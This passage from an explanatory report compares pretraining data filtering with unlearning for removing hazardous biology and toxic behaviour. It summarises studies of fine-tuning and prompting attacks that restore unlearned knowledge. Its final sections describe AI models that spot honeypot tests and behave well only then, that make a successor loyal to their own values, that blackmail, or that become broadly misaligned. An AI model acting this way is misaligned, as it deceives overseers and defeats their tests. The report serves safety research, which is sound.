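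However, poisoned documents are an extreme case. They all teach the same simple association with the same trigger, whereas hazardous knowledge consists of many facts spread over many papers. A filter that misses 250 virology papers may let through 250 unrelated findings, each of which the model sees once. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, even though the larger models trained on more text and so saw more of the medical tokens that the filter had missed. Their result is better evidence about knowledge than the poisoning experiment. Both findings may hold, because a dangerous fact repeated on many pages would behave more like a poison than a whole field of medicine does. No one has measured how many missed documents it takes to teach a frontier model a dangerous skill.

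### What filters remove by mistake

Filters make most of their mistakes on text that resembles the target, which for hazardous biology is mainly legitimate science. The random sample that O'Brien and colleagues published from their keyword list includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "hematopoiesis" (the formation of blood cells) alongside the names of dangerous viruses. A page that mentions two such terms is removed unless the classifier reviews it. When Chen and colleagues filtered more aggressively, harmless chemistry and biology were worst affected.

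Quality filters can have a similar effect. They look for text with unusual statistics in order to remove noise, such as garbled pages. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that highly technical papers and minority languages also have unusual statistics. In its experiments, code was a small part of a mostly English corpus. A common filter that scores text by perplexity improved the models' overall results but left them very weak at tasks involving code and other symbols. The paper's own method, which uses word frequencies, did less damage.

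*Data Caricatures* (2025) finds that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in open pretraining corpora, and notes that the word list used to filter C4 removes a disproportionate amount of it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering strategies they describe. Filtering reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination less visible in the data. A word list flags the same terms in an insult and in a discussion by the people the insult targets.

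Better training data for the classifiers would help, but it is hard to get. *Not Safe for All* (2026) examines the same problem in image generators' safety filters, which treat dialect differently from standard American English. The researchers trained one filter on equal amounts of text from six varieties of English, but noted that this much labelled text does not exist for marginalised dialects. They also tested sampling equally from each variety during training, which needs no new data.

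The best-documented case of this kind of bias comes from OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2. The company trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images, starting with a few hundred examples of each and adding labels for difficult cases. It set the thresholds to catch nearly all such images. The filters removed about 5% of the data set, and most of the removed images did not violate any rule.

To check the result, OpenAI trained one image model on the filtered data and another on the original data. When asked for a picture of a CEO, the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men. Filtering had also made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9%. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often, and that the classifiers might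 also have been biased.

OpenAI's correction gave more weight to the kinds of images that the filter had made rarer. Suppose a data set is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Two-thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting every dog twice during training restores the balance. For real images, OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered data, and used the weight

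w = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. For the next version, OpenAI also made the filters less strict. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women.

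A developer could use similar weights to restore the share of general biology in a filtered text corpus. But weighting works only if enough examples remain after filtering. If a filter removes every page in a dialect, there are no pages left to weight.

### Where to draw the boundary

A better classifier would stop confusing dialect with abuse, but with dual-use text the difficulty is deciding what the correct label is. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that precise rules about such material usually leave grey areas that people can exploit. They did not try to solve this problem and used WMDP as their target.

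People can agree on which concepts have both harmful and harmless uses. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a test of whether unlearning can respect context, used a GPT-5 classifier to extract concepts from harmful prompts and keep those that also occur in harmless requests. Two graduate students checked about 1,000 of the results. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, they agreed about 90% of the time. Whether a model should know a dual-use concept still depends on how much the developer values its use in research and how much it fears the misuse.

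Even a classifier that always identified a text's subject correctly might remove the wrong text. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier detects medical knowledge, whereas a developer wants to remove whatever improves the model's medical ability. A page on laboratory technique or statistics might help with virology without mentioning a virus. The distances from which a model inferred Paris in *Connecting the Dots* are an extreme case.

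Chen and colleagues, like Rathi and Radford, suggest estimating how much each piece of training data contributes to the dangerous ability, then removing the most influential pieces. This might find text that a subject classifier misses, but it wouldn't settle the dual-use question, since the most influential documents may also be the most useful to vaccine researchers.

### Whether unlearning avoids the problem

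Finding the data is easier for unlearning than for filtering. A filter needs high recall because the model still learns from every document the filter misses, whereas a developer can unlearn using only the clearest examples of hazardous text. Glarou and Jaggi made a similar choice when they suppressed a model's medical knowledge using only the most clearly medical part of the text they had filtered out. They note that the best data for suppression may differ from the data to remove. They did not test how classifier errors affect the result.

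A method applied after training can also work from an incomplete list of the undesired data. Shilov and colleagues cite Redirection for Erasing Memory, which moves undesired knowledge into newly added neurons and still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful data. Gradient routing similarly tolerates an incomplete list, but it has to be used during pretraining.

False positives are more harmful in unlearning than in filtering. If a filter removes a harmless page about vaccines, the model can usually learn the same facts from other pages. But if that page ends up in the forget set, training makes the model worse at the subject. The developer therefore needs a clean forget set and a retain set that covers closely related material the model should keep.

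Choosing the forget and retain sets for unlearning requires deciding where the undesired data ends, just as filtering does. WMDP draws its retain set from general biology papers and, using the same kind of keyword sorting as a filter, excludes those on the topics of the test questions. The edited models also did worse in introductory virology, which shows that choosing the forget set carefully does not confine the damage to the intended subject.

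Unlearning has a clearer advantage when the developer gets the boundary wrong, because redrawing the forget set and repeating the edit takes far less work than correcting a filter and pretraining again. If a filter removes too little, the developer has to retrain or unlearn what got through, which takes more work than fixing the mistake of removing too much.

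## Does the model stay ignorant when it is trained further?

A developer who chooses the forget set badly can redo the unlearning for a few dollars, but that is an advantage only if the unlearning lasts. Many people who download an open-weight model train it further on their own data, and an attacker may train it on the material the developer removed. If a few dollars of training restores the knowledge, unlearning cannot replace retraining for a model that anyone can modify.

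### What the first tests found

Researchers suspected early on that fine-tuning leaves old capabilities in place. In 2023, Jain and colleagues studied small models trained on artificial tasks and concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a capability, and that a little relevant training revives the capability.

A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has read 1,000 facts about viruses, and the strength with which it gives fact i is

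zᵢ = g × kᵢ

where kᵢ is 1 if the parameters hold the fact and 0 if they don't, and g is a gate that all the facts share. An edit that lowers g to 0 silences all 1,000 facts. Training on one of them raises g again, and the other 999 return with it. In a model that never read about viruses, every kᵢ is 0, so training on one fact teaches the model only that fact.

In 2024 Deeb and Roger designed a test that can tell these cases apart. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the removed facts, then asked about other facts of the same kind that the models could not guess from the first ones. Accuracy on these other facts returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites this as evidence that current methods fail to remove knowledge from the parameters.

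Łucki and colleagues reported in the same year that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability that RMU had suppressed. Unrelated examples cannot teach virology, so the model must have kept that knowledge. In 2025 Che and colleagues needed no more than 16 steps of fine-tuning to undo the best unlearning methods they tested, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models, trained on filtered data, had not caught up with the unfiltered model after 10,000 steps.

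### Reviving knowledge or teaching it again

Most recovery tests train the model on the subject it was supposed to forget, which would teach the subject even to a model that had truly forgotten it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) therefore proposes that tests add as little new information to the model as possible.

*Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar objection to a different kind of test, in which the attacker optimises the numbers that represent the prompt instead of writing words. These attacks can make a model produce any information, so their success does not show that the model had retained the information.

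These objections do not affect the results with unrelated examples, and Deeb and Roger avoided most of the problem by testing the model on facts they had left out of the further training. Another solution is to give the same training to a model that never saw the data. If the unlearned model learns the facts faster, the difference comes from something it kept.

### Microsoft's test with invented authors

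*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether questions alone, without further training, could recover facts that a model had unlearned. The study used TOFU, the collection of invented biographies, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters. Microsoft Research publicised it in November 2026 in a post called *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

Researchers fine-tuned a model on 200 fictional authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of them. Another language model rewrote the 40 questions about these two authors in eight styles, and reworded the prompts that failed. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

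| Method | Forget Quality | Answers recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Forget Quality compares the model's behaviour on the forget set with that of a model trained without the two authors. It is a p-value, so a high score on 40 questions means only that a statistical test found no clear difference between the models. The paper's abstract reports Forget Quality above 0.91 together with recovery rates of 72.8% to 84.3%, but the 84.3% is for RMU, which had a Forget Quality of 0.765. The three methods above 0.91 had recovery rates of 72.8% to 75.3%.

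The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not run the same attacks on a model that had never seen the biographies. Such a model would probably score above zero. The paper's leading example is a model's correct answer that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone could guess from the name. The judge also gave 0.739 to a reply that got both of his parents' occupations wrong. When one of the researchers checked ten replies by hand, the judge was right about seven.

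Some of the recovered answers would be very hard to guess. One model reproduced the biography's sentence about how a second author's writing drew on his father's artistic skills and his mother's expertise in sociology. The study therefore shows that some of the knowledge survived, but not that three-quarters of it did. The plainest style of question succeeded 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so elaborate prompts weren't essential.

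When Gupta and colleagues translated the questions into seven other languages, only 2.95% of the replies counted as leaks. They acknowledge that the two figures are not comparable, because they measured these leaks by word overlap and did not rework the prompts after failures.

### Answers that unlearned models still prefer

Researchers can also look for retained knowledge without training or attacking the model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models that other groups had put through unlearning on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They concluded that most of the methods hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

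The Chinese news site ifeng gives figures from the study in *Anthropic Exposes AI's Fake Forgetting* (2026). Some of the models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing when they chose among the letters A to D. The researchers then dropped the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. In several models, returning a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought back some answers.

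The other nine models did not pass this threshold. They may have lost more of the knowledge or suppressed it in a way the ranking test does not detect.

### Copying a model that never knew

Lee and colleagues ran the comparison that the Microsoft study lacked. They trained a bilingual model to copy one that had never learned Korean, and it still relearned Korean faster than a model trained to copy the same one from random parameters. This matters because a method based on outputs can do no better than match the outputs of a retrained model.

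The bilingual model had 100 million parameters and had trained on a billion tokens each of English and Korean. The researchers trained all the models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and the copy with the old parameters improved faster at every rate. The same happened in arithmetic, where the researchers wanted to remove multiplication and division. Re-teaching cannot explain the gap, since all the models saw the same text.

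A copy that starts from random parameters avoids the problem, but a developer who already has a retrained reference model doesn't need a copy. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the reference with an ordinary unlearned model. They then used distillation, which means training one model to copy another's outputs. Their new model started from random parameters and learned to copy the unlearned model on the original corpus, without labels.

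The Korean documents can stay in the corpus. If entropy maximisation has made the unlearned model's predictions on Korean nearly even across all tokens, the new model learns almost nothing about Korean by copying them. The predictions on English text are still informative. The distilled models relearned much more slowly than the unlearned ones, and in some cases about as slowly as models trained on filtered data. RMU was a worse starting point in arithmetic, where it had left more of the skill it was meant to remove and done more damage to the one it was meant to keep.

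### Adding noise before distillation

Distilling into a completely new model means training from scratch. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model and repair it by distillation, a method they call UNDO. The damaged parameters are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

where N is random noise of the kind normally used to start training, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. If α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a parameter of 0.5 that meets a noise value of 0.3 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.218. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the model starts again from random parameters.

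The damaged model then learns to copy the undamaged unlearned one. Training stops when it regains 95% of that model's performance on the retain domain, or after one pass through the pretraining data. To measure durability, the researchers fine-tune the result on the forget domain and calculate

R = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

where P is each model's performance on the forget domain after the attack. R is 0 if the method resists no better than plain unlearning, and 1 if it resists as well as training on perfectly filtered data.

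On Korean, R rose roughly in proportion to the compute used for repair. Replacing a fifth of the old model (α = 0.2) helped noticeably, but arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. The scale of the noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the parameters without adding noise could also work. Two earlier methods designed to resist fine-tuning lost much of their protection after 500 steps of attack, while UNDO held up better at every attack strength tested.

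### Removal after training or partial retraining

At its strongest setting, UNDO matched filtered training with 60–80% of the compute and labels for 0.01% of the data. However, Lee and colleagues measured compute by counting training steps, and a distillation step takes more compute because it also runs the model being copied. By the standard approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and running a second model of the same size takes two more. If the steps process equal amounts of text, 60–80% of the steps takes 80–107% of the compute of filtered training.

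For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which cost about $40,000 to pretrain, the total would then be $32,000 to $43,000, so the saving in compute would largely disappear. The method would still need fewer labels, which may matter more than compute to a developer with trillions of unsorted tokens.

Like retraining, the strong version needs the original corpus, or something like it, and nearly as much computing as the original training, so a hospital that adapted somebody else's model could not use it. But the developer can still choose the forget domain after training, once testers have found a problem. As in ordinary unlearning, examples of that domain are enough to specify what to remove.

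Companies often distil a large model, training a small one to copy it, because the small one costs less to run. If a company already plans to do this, unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost. But this protects only the small model, so the company would still have to keep the large one on its own servers.

The evidence is also much weaker for hazardous knowledge than for Korean. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version of the method (α = 0.25, with no noise) to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, and tested it on WMDP. The model relearned biology and cybersecurity more slowly than after unlearning alone. But its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods balanced durability and general ability about as well. The researchers suspect that the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much text as the model's pretraining, but they have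 not shown that a longer repair would work.

### Newer unlearning methods

Several papers from 2026 present methods meant to make unlearning last without the compute that distillation requires. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* targets minor components of a model's activations. It reports much lower accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after a relearning attack, with general performance intact.

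*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a technique called update-matched unlearning to existing unlearning methods. With Llama-3.2-3B, the technique reduced how much forgotten knowledge the model recovered after fine-tuning on either the forgotten material or ordinary instructions. When the researchers raised the share of forgotten data in the attack from 10% to 30%, the treated models recovered more, but still less than models unlearned without the technique.

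*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes each parameter matrix as a whole instead of adjusting its entries separately. The researchers removed a tenth of a data set, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on a tenth of what they had removed. They measured how much of an answer's opening the model needed to reproduce the rest. The technique reduced recovery for every unlearning objective they tried, and when they combined it with NPO, the model stayed close to a retrained one throughout the attack.

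This is progress, because the retrained model is the right comparison. But the attack was small, and an attacker with the parameters can choose a larger one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* points out that no standard benchmark tests unlearned models against an attacker who knows the unlearning method and adapts to it. Che and colleagues' result is a reason for caution, since the methods they undid in 16 steps had also looked successful in earlier tests.

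### Filtering viral proteins

There is more reason to expect filtering to last through further training, because the model never learned what the attacker wants to restore. The most detailed test of this in models trained on something other than ordinary language is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues published in October 2026. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

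A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters, and can then help predict how a mutation will affect the protein. This is useful in medicine but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developers usually release such models with open weights. The training data for two well-known models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, already excluded many viral sequences.

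Maiwald and colleagues sorted viral proteins into nested tiers:

| Tier | Proteins included |
|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and close relatives from other organisms |
| 1 | All viral proteins |
| 2 | Viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) |
| 3 | Viruses that infect humans |
| 4 | Viral pathogens of concern |
| 5 | Influenza A |

The models had 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Each trained on about 315 billion tokens, either from the full data or from a version without one of the first four tiers. At 3 billion parameters, only tiers 0 and 1 were tested.

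As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without tier 1 improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting viral mutations, but 99% as much on non-viral ones. The effect differed greatly between virus families. At 3 billion parameters, most of the loss came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, while predictions for the influenza family were hardly worse.

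The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table shows the compute needed to match them at filling in hidden letters, and its cost at $4 per chip-hour. The figures for the models with 150 million and 650 million parameters are for bacterial and unclassified viruses.

| Parameters | Operations | Cost |
|---|---|---|
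| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 × 10¹⁸ | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 × 10¹⁸ | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 × 10¹⁸ | $47–79 |

At 650 million parameters, restoring performance cost about $4 to $6 for pathogens of concern and $2 or less for human-infecting viruses in general. Performance therefore recovered sooner on the proteins most relevant to misuse than on the bacterial and unclassified ones. Recovery slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins.

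A filtered model can recover some of the removed ability even from permitted data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins. Its score on viral mutations rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to the unfiltered model before fine-tuning. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, which still scored 0.091 higher. O'Brien and colleagues had seen no such recovery when they trained on harmless Wikipedia text, but that text was much less closely related to the filtered subject.

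The researchers conclude that filtering is moderately effective, but that someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data can undo it. They trained each model only once and used a single architecture. They also tested only one way of fine-tuning, so attacks that need fewer resources may exist.

### Why the studies disagree

Estimates of how long filtering lasts vary enormously.

| Study | Removal and model size | Measure | Further training | Outcome |
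|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Document filter, 6.9 billion | Hazardous biology questions | 305 million tokens | Still below unfiltered model |
| Rathi and Radford | Document filter, 1.8 billion | Loss on medical text | 1.5 times as many tokens as after RMU | Full recovery |
| Rathi and Radford | Token removal, 1.8 billion | Loss on medical text | 13 times as many tokens as after RMU | Full recovery |
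| Glarou and Jaggi | Document filter, 1 billion | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens | Full recovery |
| Glarou and Jaggi | DETER, 1 billion | Loss on medical papers | 2.09 million tokens | Full recovery |
| Roland and colleagues | Document filter or GRAM, 800 million | Loss on removed domains | About 0.5 million tokens per domain | Both resisted better than unlearning |
| Lee and colleagues | UNDO, 100 million | Loss on Korean | 500 steps | As slow as retrained model at strongest setting |
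| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein filter, 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | 0.8–1.3 billion tokens | Full recovery |

Much of the variation comes from what is measured. A model can lower its loss on medical papers by learning their vocabulary and format, which takes little text, but to answer a question about a virus it needs the specific fact. The results also depend on when recovery counts as complete. Glarou and Jaggi, like Maiwald and colleagues, use the point at which the filtered model matches an unfiltered model that has not been fine-tuned. The same fine-tuning would also improve the unfiltered model, so part of what they count as recovery is adaptation to a type of text.

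The effect of model size depends on how the researchers set the training budget. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text and found that recovery took a shrinking share of pretraining compute. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text and found that the share grew with model size, although they had expected larger models to need fewer tokens. Larger models improved faster with each step, but filtering had also left them further behind.

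A stronger filter leaves an attacker more to restore, but with diminishing returns. For the 650-million-parameter protein model, removing 42 times as many sequences increased the damage to viral predictions only 1.6 times. With web text, a document filter also leaves some text about the subject in the pages it keeps, which may be why Rathi and Radford found token removal much harder to reverse than document filtering.

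Filters can even rank in the opposite order when recovery is measured as a share of pretraining tokens instead of in dollars. The protein filter looks weak because recovery cost only $79, but recovery took up to 0.4% of the number of tokens used in pretraining. For Glarou and Jaggi's document filter, it took about 0.0005%. At the chip prices assumed earlier, 0.4% of a frontier training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $700,000, and 0.0005% would cost about $900. Neither extrapolation deserves much trust, but the gap between them shows how little we can infer about a frontier model from these experiments.

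### Whether data is the real obstacle

Every attack in the table used text or sequences that the researchers already had. O'Brien and colleagues argue that finding such material would be harder for an attacker than paying for the chips. Maiwald and colleagues generally agree, but estimate that one of O'Brien's fine-tuning runs would cost only about $50. They left the cost of finding data out of their own study because most viral sequences are public, which they note may not be true of other kinds of data.

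Their results offer some support for controlling access to data. When they removed only some virus families, the models got worse mostly on those families, so they had not learned much about a missing family from the others. An attacker who could not get the sequences would therefore have trouble restoring the ability. Controlling access would work only for data that is not already public, such as newly sequenced viruses or unpublished laboratory results.

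The clearest advantage of filtering over ordinary unlearning is that anyone who wants to restore a filtered model must supply the missing knowledge. With many unlearned models, training on a handful of the removed facts brings back the others, and sometimes unrelated text is enough. An attacker with no expertise in virology could therefore reverse the unlearning, and a hospital could do so by accident when training the model further.

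This advantage lasts only until one capable group assembles the data. If that group publishes the retrained parameters, everyone else can download them without needing the data, the chips or the expertise.

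## Does filtering work for behaviour as it does for facts?

Filtering out scientific text left models that knew less of that material and were slow to relearn it, yet two studies from 2025 found that models trained on less toxic text could be harder to make safe. These results seem to conflict, but the difference may lie in what an attacker has to supply. Restoring virology in a filtered model requires virology text, while making a model abusive requires no special material because abuse consists mostly of ordinary words.

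### Adding 4chan to the training data

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the group that designed WMDP) trained billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, until these made up as much as 25% of the data. They used C4 as the clean text, although Mendu and colleagues classed about 2% of its pages as toxic.

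The uncorrected models became more toxic as the share of 4chan in their training data rose, up to 20%, as expected from next-token training. The researchers then corrected the models by steering. They looked for the direction in the activations that separates toxic from harmless text, and pushed the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity while the model wrote. The table gives toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. ToxiGen's prompts concern minorities and other groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts are sentence openings that tend to provoke abuse.

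| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

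The lowest scores come with a large rise in loss, so a fair comparison uses models with similar losses. With weak steering, the 4chan model was less than half as toxic on ToxiGen as the C4 model. On Real Toxicity Prompts its advantage was smaller, and it disappeared under heavier steering: the 4chan model with medium steering scored 14.3, while the C4 model with strong steering scored 13.3 at almost the same loss.

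Preference optimisation also worked better on the model trained with 4chan data, which had a ToxiGen score of 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the model trained on C4 alone. The 4chan data helped supervised fine-tuning only slightly (37.6 against 39.3). Toxicity after steering rose again once 4chan exceeded 10% of the data.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as

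Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other features j

where each v is a direction of length one. If the directions for toxicity and, say, politics overlap heavily, steering away from toxicity also disturbs what the model does with politics, much as unlearning one subject damages related ones. In a tiny model with 12 features and four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added more data containing it. A model that has seen plenty of abuse may therefore have a cleaner direction to steer along.

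The evidence for this in the larger models is modest. Classifiers that detect toxicity from single attention heads were more accurate when the model's training data included 4chan, but only by about one percentage point on average. The gain was larger for the most accurate heads, which are the ones that steering uses.

### Training only on the safest text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web text from 0 (harmless) to 5 and pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different selections of it. All the models then received the same kind of post-training, including examples of refusals, and nearly all of them refused harmful requests. Differences between the models appeared when the researchers trained them further on harmless school mathematics problems and repeated the requests.

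| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text scored 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text from levels 1–3 added | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With warning tags added, and a search that avoids them | 8.4% |

The strictest filter made the model slightly less safe, but each addition to the training data made it safer. The researchers rewrote text to keep the facts and add context, so a caption for a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned the worst text, levels 4 and 5, into dialogues in which an assistant declines a request, and then into articles about why such requests are harmful.

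Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. However, their filter removed everything above level 0, including text that only touches on sensitive subjects, so their result is weak evidence about a filter that removes outright abuse but keeps discussion of it.

The warning tags resemble Korbak and colleagues' "bad" markers. While writing, the model considers several continuations and discards those most likely to be followed by a tag. About 30% of harmful requests succeeded when the tags were added only during fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when the model had learned them in pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports that models using this search were safest when such data appeared from the start.

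Filtering reduces some undesired output. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image generators produced more unsafe pictures as the share of unsafe training images rose. But a model trained on no unsafe images still produced some unsafe pictures, and did so in 9.6% of cases even with a component designed for safety. Later fine-tuning on only safe images raised the rate of unsafe pictures for every model tested.

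### Precise facts and general tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues suggested how to reconcile these results with their own success in filtering biology. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. A tendency, such as being abusive or trying to comply with a harmful request, requires no precise knowledge, and a model can pick it up from all kinds of text. The idea that a model needs to see bad material to avoid it would then apply to tendencies but not to facts.

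They tested this on two of Maini and colleagues' models, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. In one attack they fine-tuned the models on 3,900 harmful requests with answers, and in another they put worked examples of compliance in the prompt. On 250 other requests, the filtered model resisted fine-tuning only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much more vulnerable to worked examples. Circuit breaking, which had failed quickly when they fine-tuned their biology models, worked here.

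This fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the cause. The models were about a quarter of the size of the biology models, and the filter was different. The tests also scored whether a model complied and how well, whereas the biology tests measured knowledge. A model could agree to help with a weapon without having any useful information to give.

A cleaner experiment would filter a scientific subject and a tendency out of the same corpus, then attack the resulting models in the same way. The hypothesis would fail if the tendency were as hard to restore as the science. It would also fail if filtered models routinely recovered precise facts that nobody had supplied and that the remaining text did not imply. The protein models partly challenge the hypothesis, since training on non-viral proteins restored some of their ability with viral ones. However, predicting the effect of a mutation is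 more like a general skill than a fact.

Some knowledge also helps a model misbehave. Rathi and Radford describe filtering for misalignment as a separate aim from filtering dangerous capabilities. One of their examples for misalignment is information about honeypots, staged situations that test whether a model will misbehave. A model that knows how honeypots work could recognise them and behave well only then. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering should remove such knowledge more reliably than it removes a disposition to deceive.

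### Text about AI systems

The best evidence that filtering can change a tendency comes from Tice and colleagues. They gave their models 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, the model must choose whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own values. Removing most text about AI from the training data lowered the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 31% on one set of questions and from 40% to 22% on another. A strict version of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis would not predict these drops.

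The synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, which made up about 1% of the data, lowered the rates to 9% and 6%, a larger effect than filtering had. Combining the documents with filtering gave about the same result. Stories about misbehaving AI raised the first rate to 51% and left the second at 40%.

After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The model trained on extra stories about misbehaving AI also did better than the unfiltered one, as Li and colleagues' explanation would suggest. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents about well-behaved AI only in the last 1% of training. Without the instruction, the model trained this way chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time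 after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout training, so a developer could apply the method to an existing base model.

Later work found that the effect does not extend far beyond the original questions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes training a model similar in size to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On the original questions, the model trained on good examples still did best, but by a smaller margin. In conversations, good and bad examples mostly led to similar scores, and both models did at least as well as one trained on neither. On tasks where the models acted as agents, average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, which could have strengthened or weakened the effect.

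In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models with up to 110 billion parameters assign crews to trading ships, either by following an egalitarian charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 example decisions in which both rules led to the same choice. When the rules later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%, although in conversation the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

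Documents also taught rules poorly when the later examples left those rules out. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model never trained on the charter. Baines and colleagues conclude that such training helps when post-training already demonstrates the full behaviour, but does not make up for gaps or mistakes in post-training. They add that their methods may differ from those of frontier companies. Anthropic's documents and stories did reduce blackmail, and Kutasov and colleagues report that the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning.

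### Emergent misalignment

A filter could remove every example of bad behaviour and still miss data that causes it. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on computer code with security flaws and found that the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of this misbehaviour disappeared, so the code alone was not the cause.

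One explanation is that the model learned a range of characters in pretraining, and that writing insecure code without an innocent reason fits a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a test of this idea. Before fine-tuning a model, the researchers found a small set of directions in its activations that four unrelated kinds of bad data shared. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Editing the parameters after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency towards misalignment.

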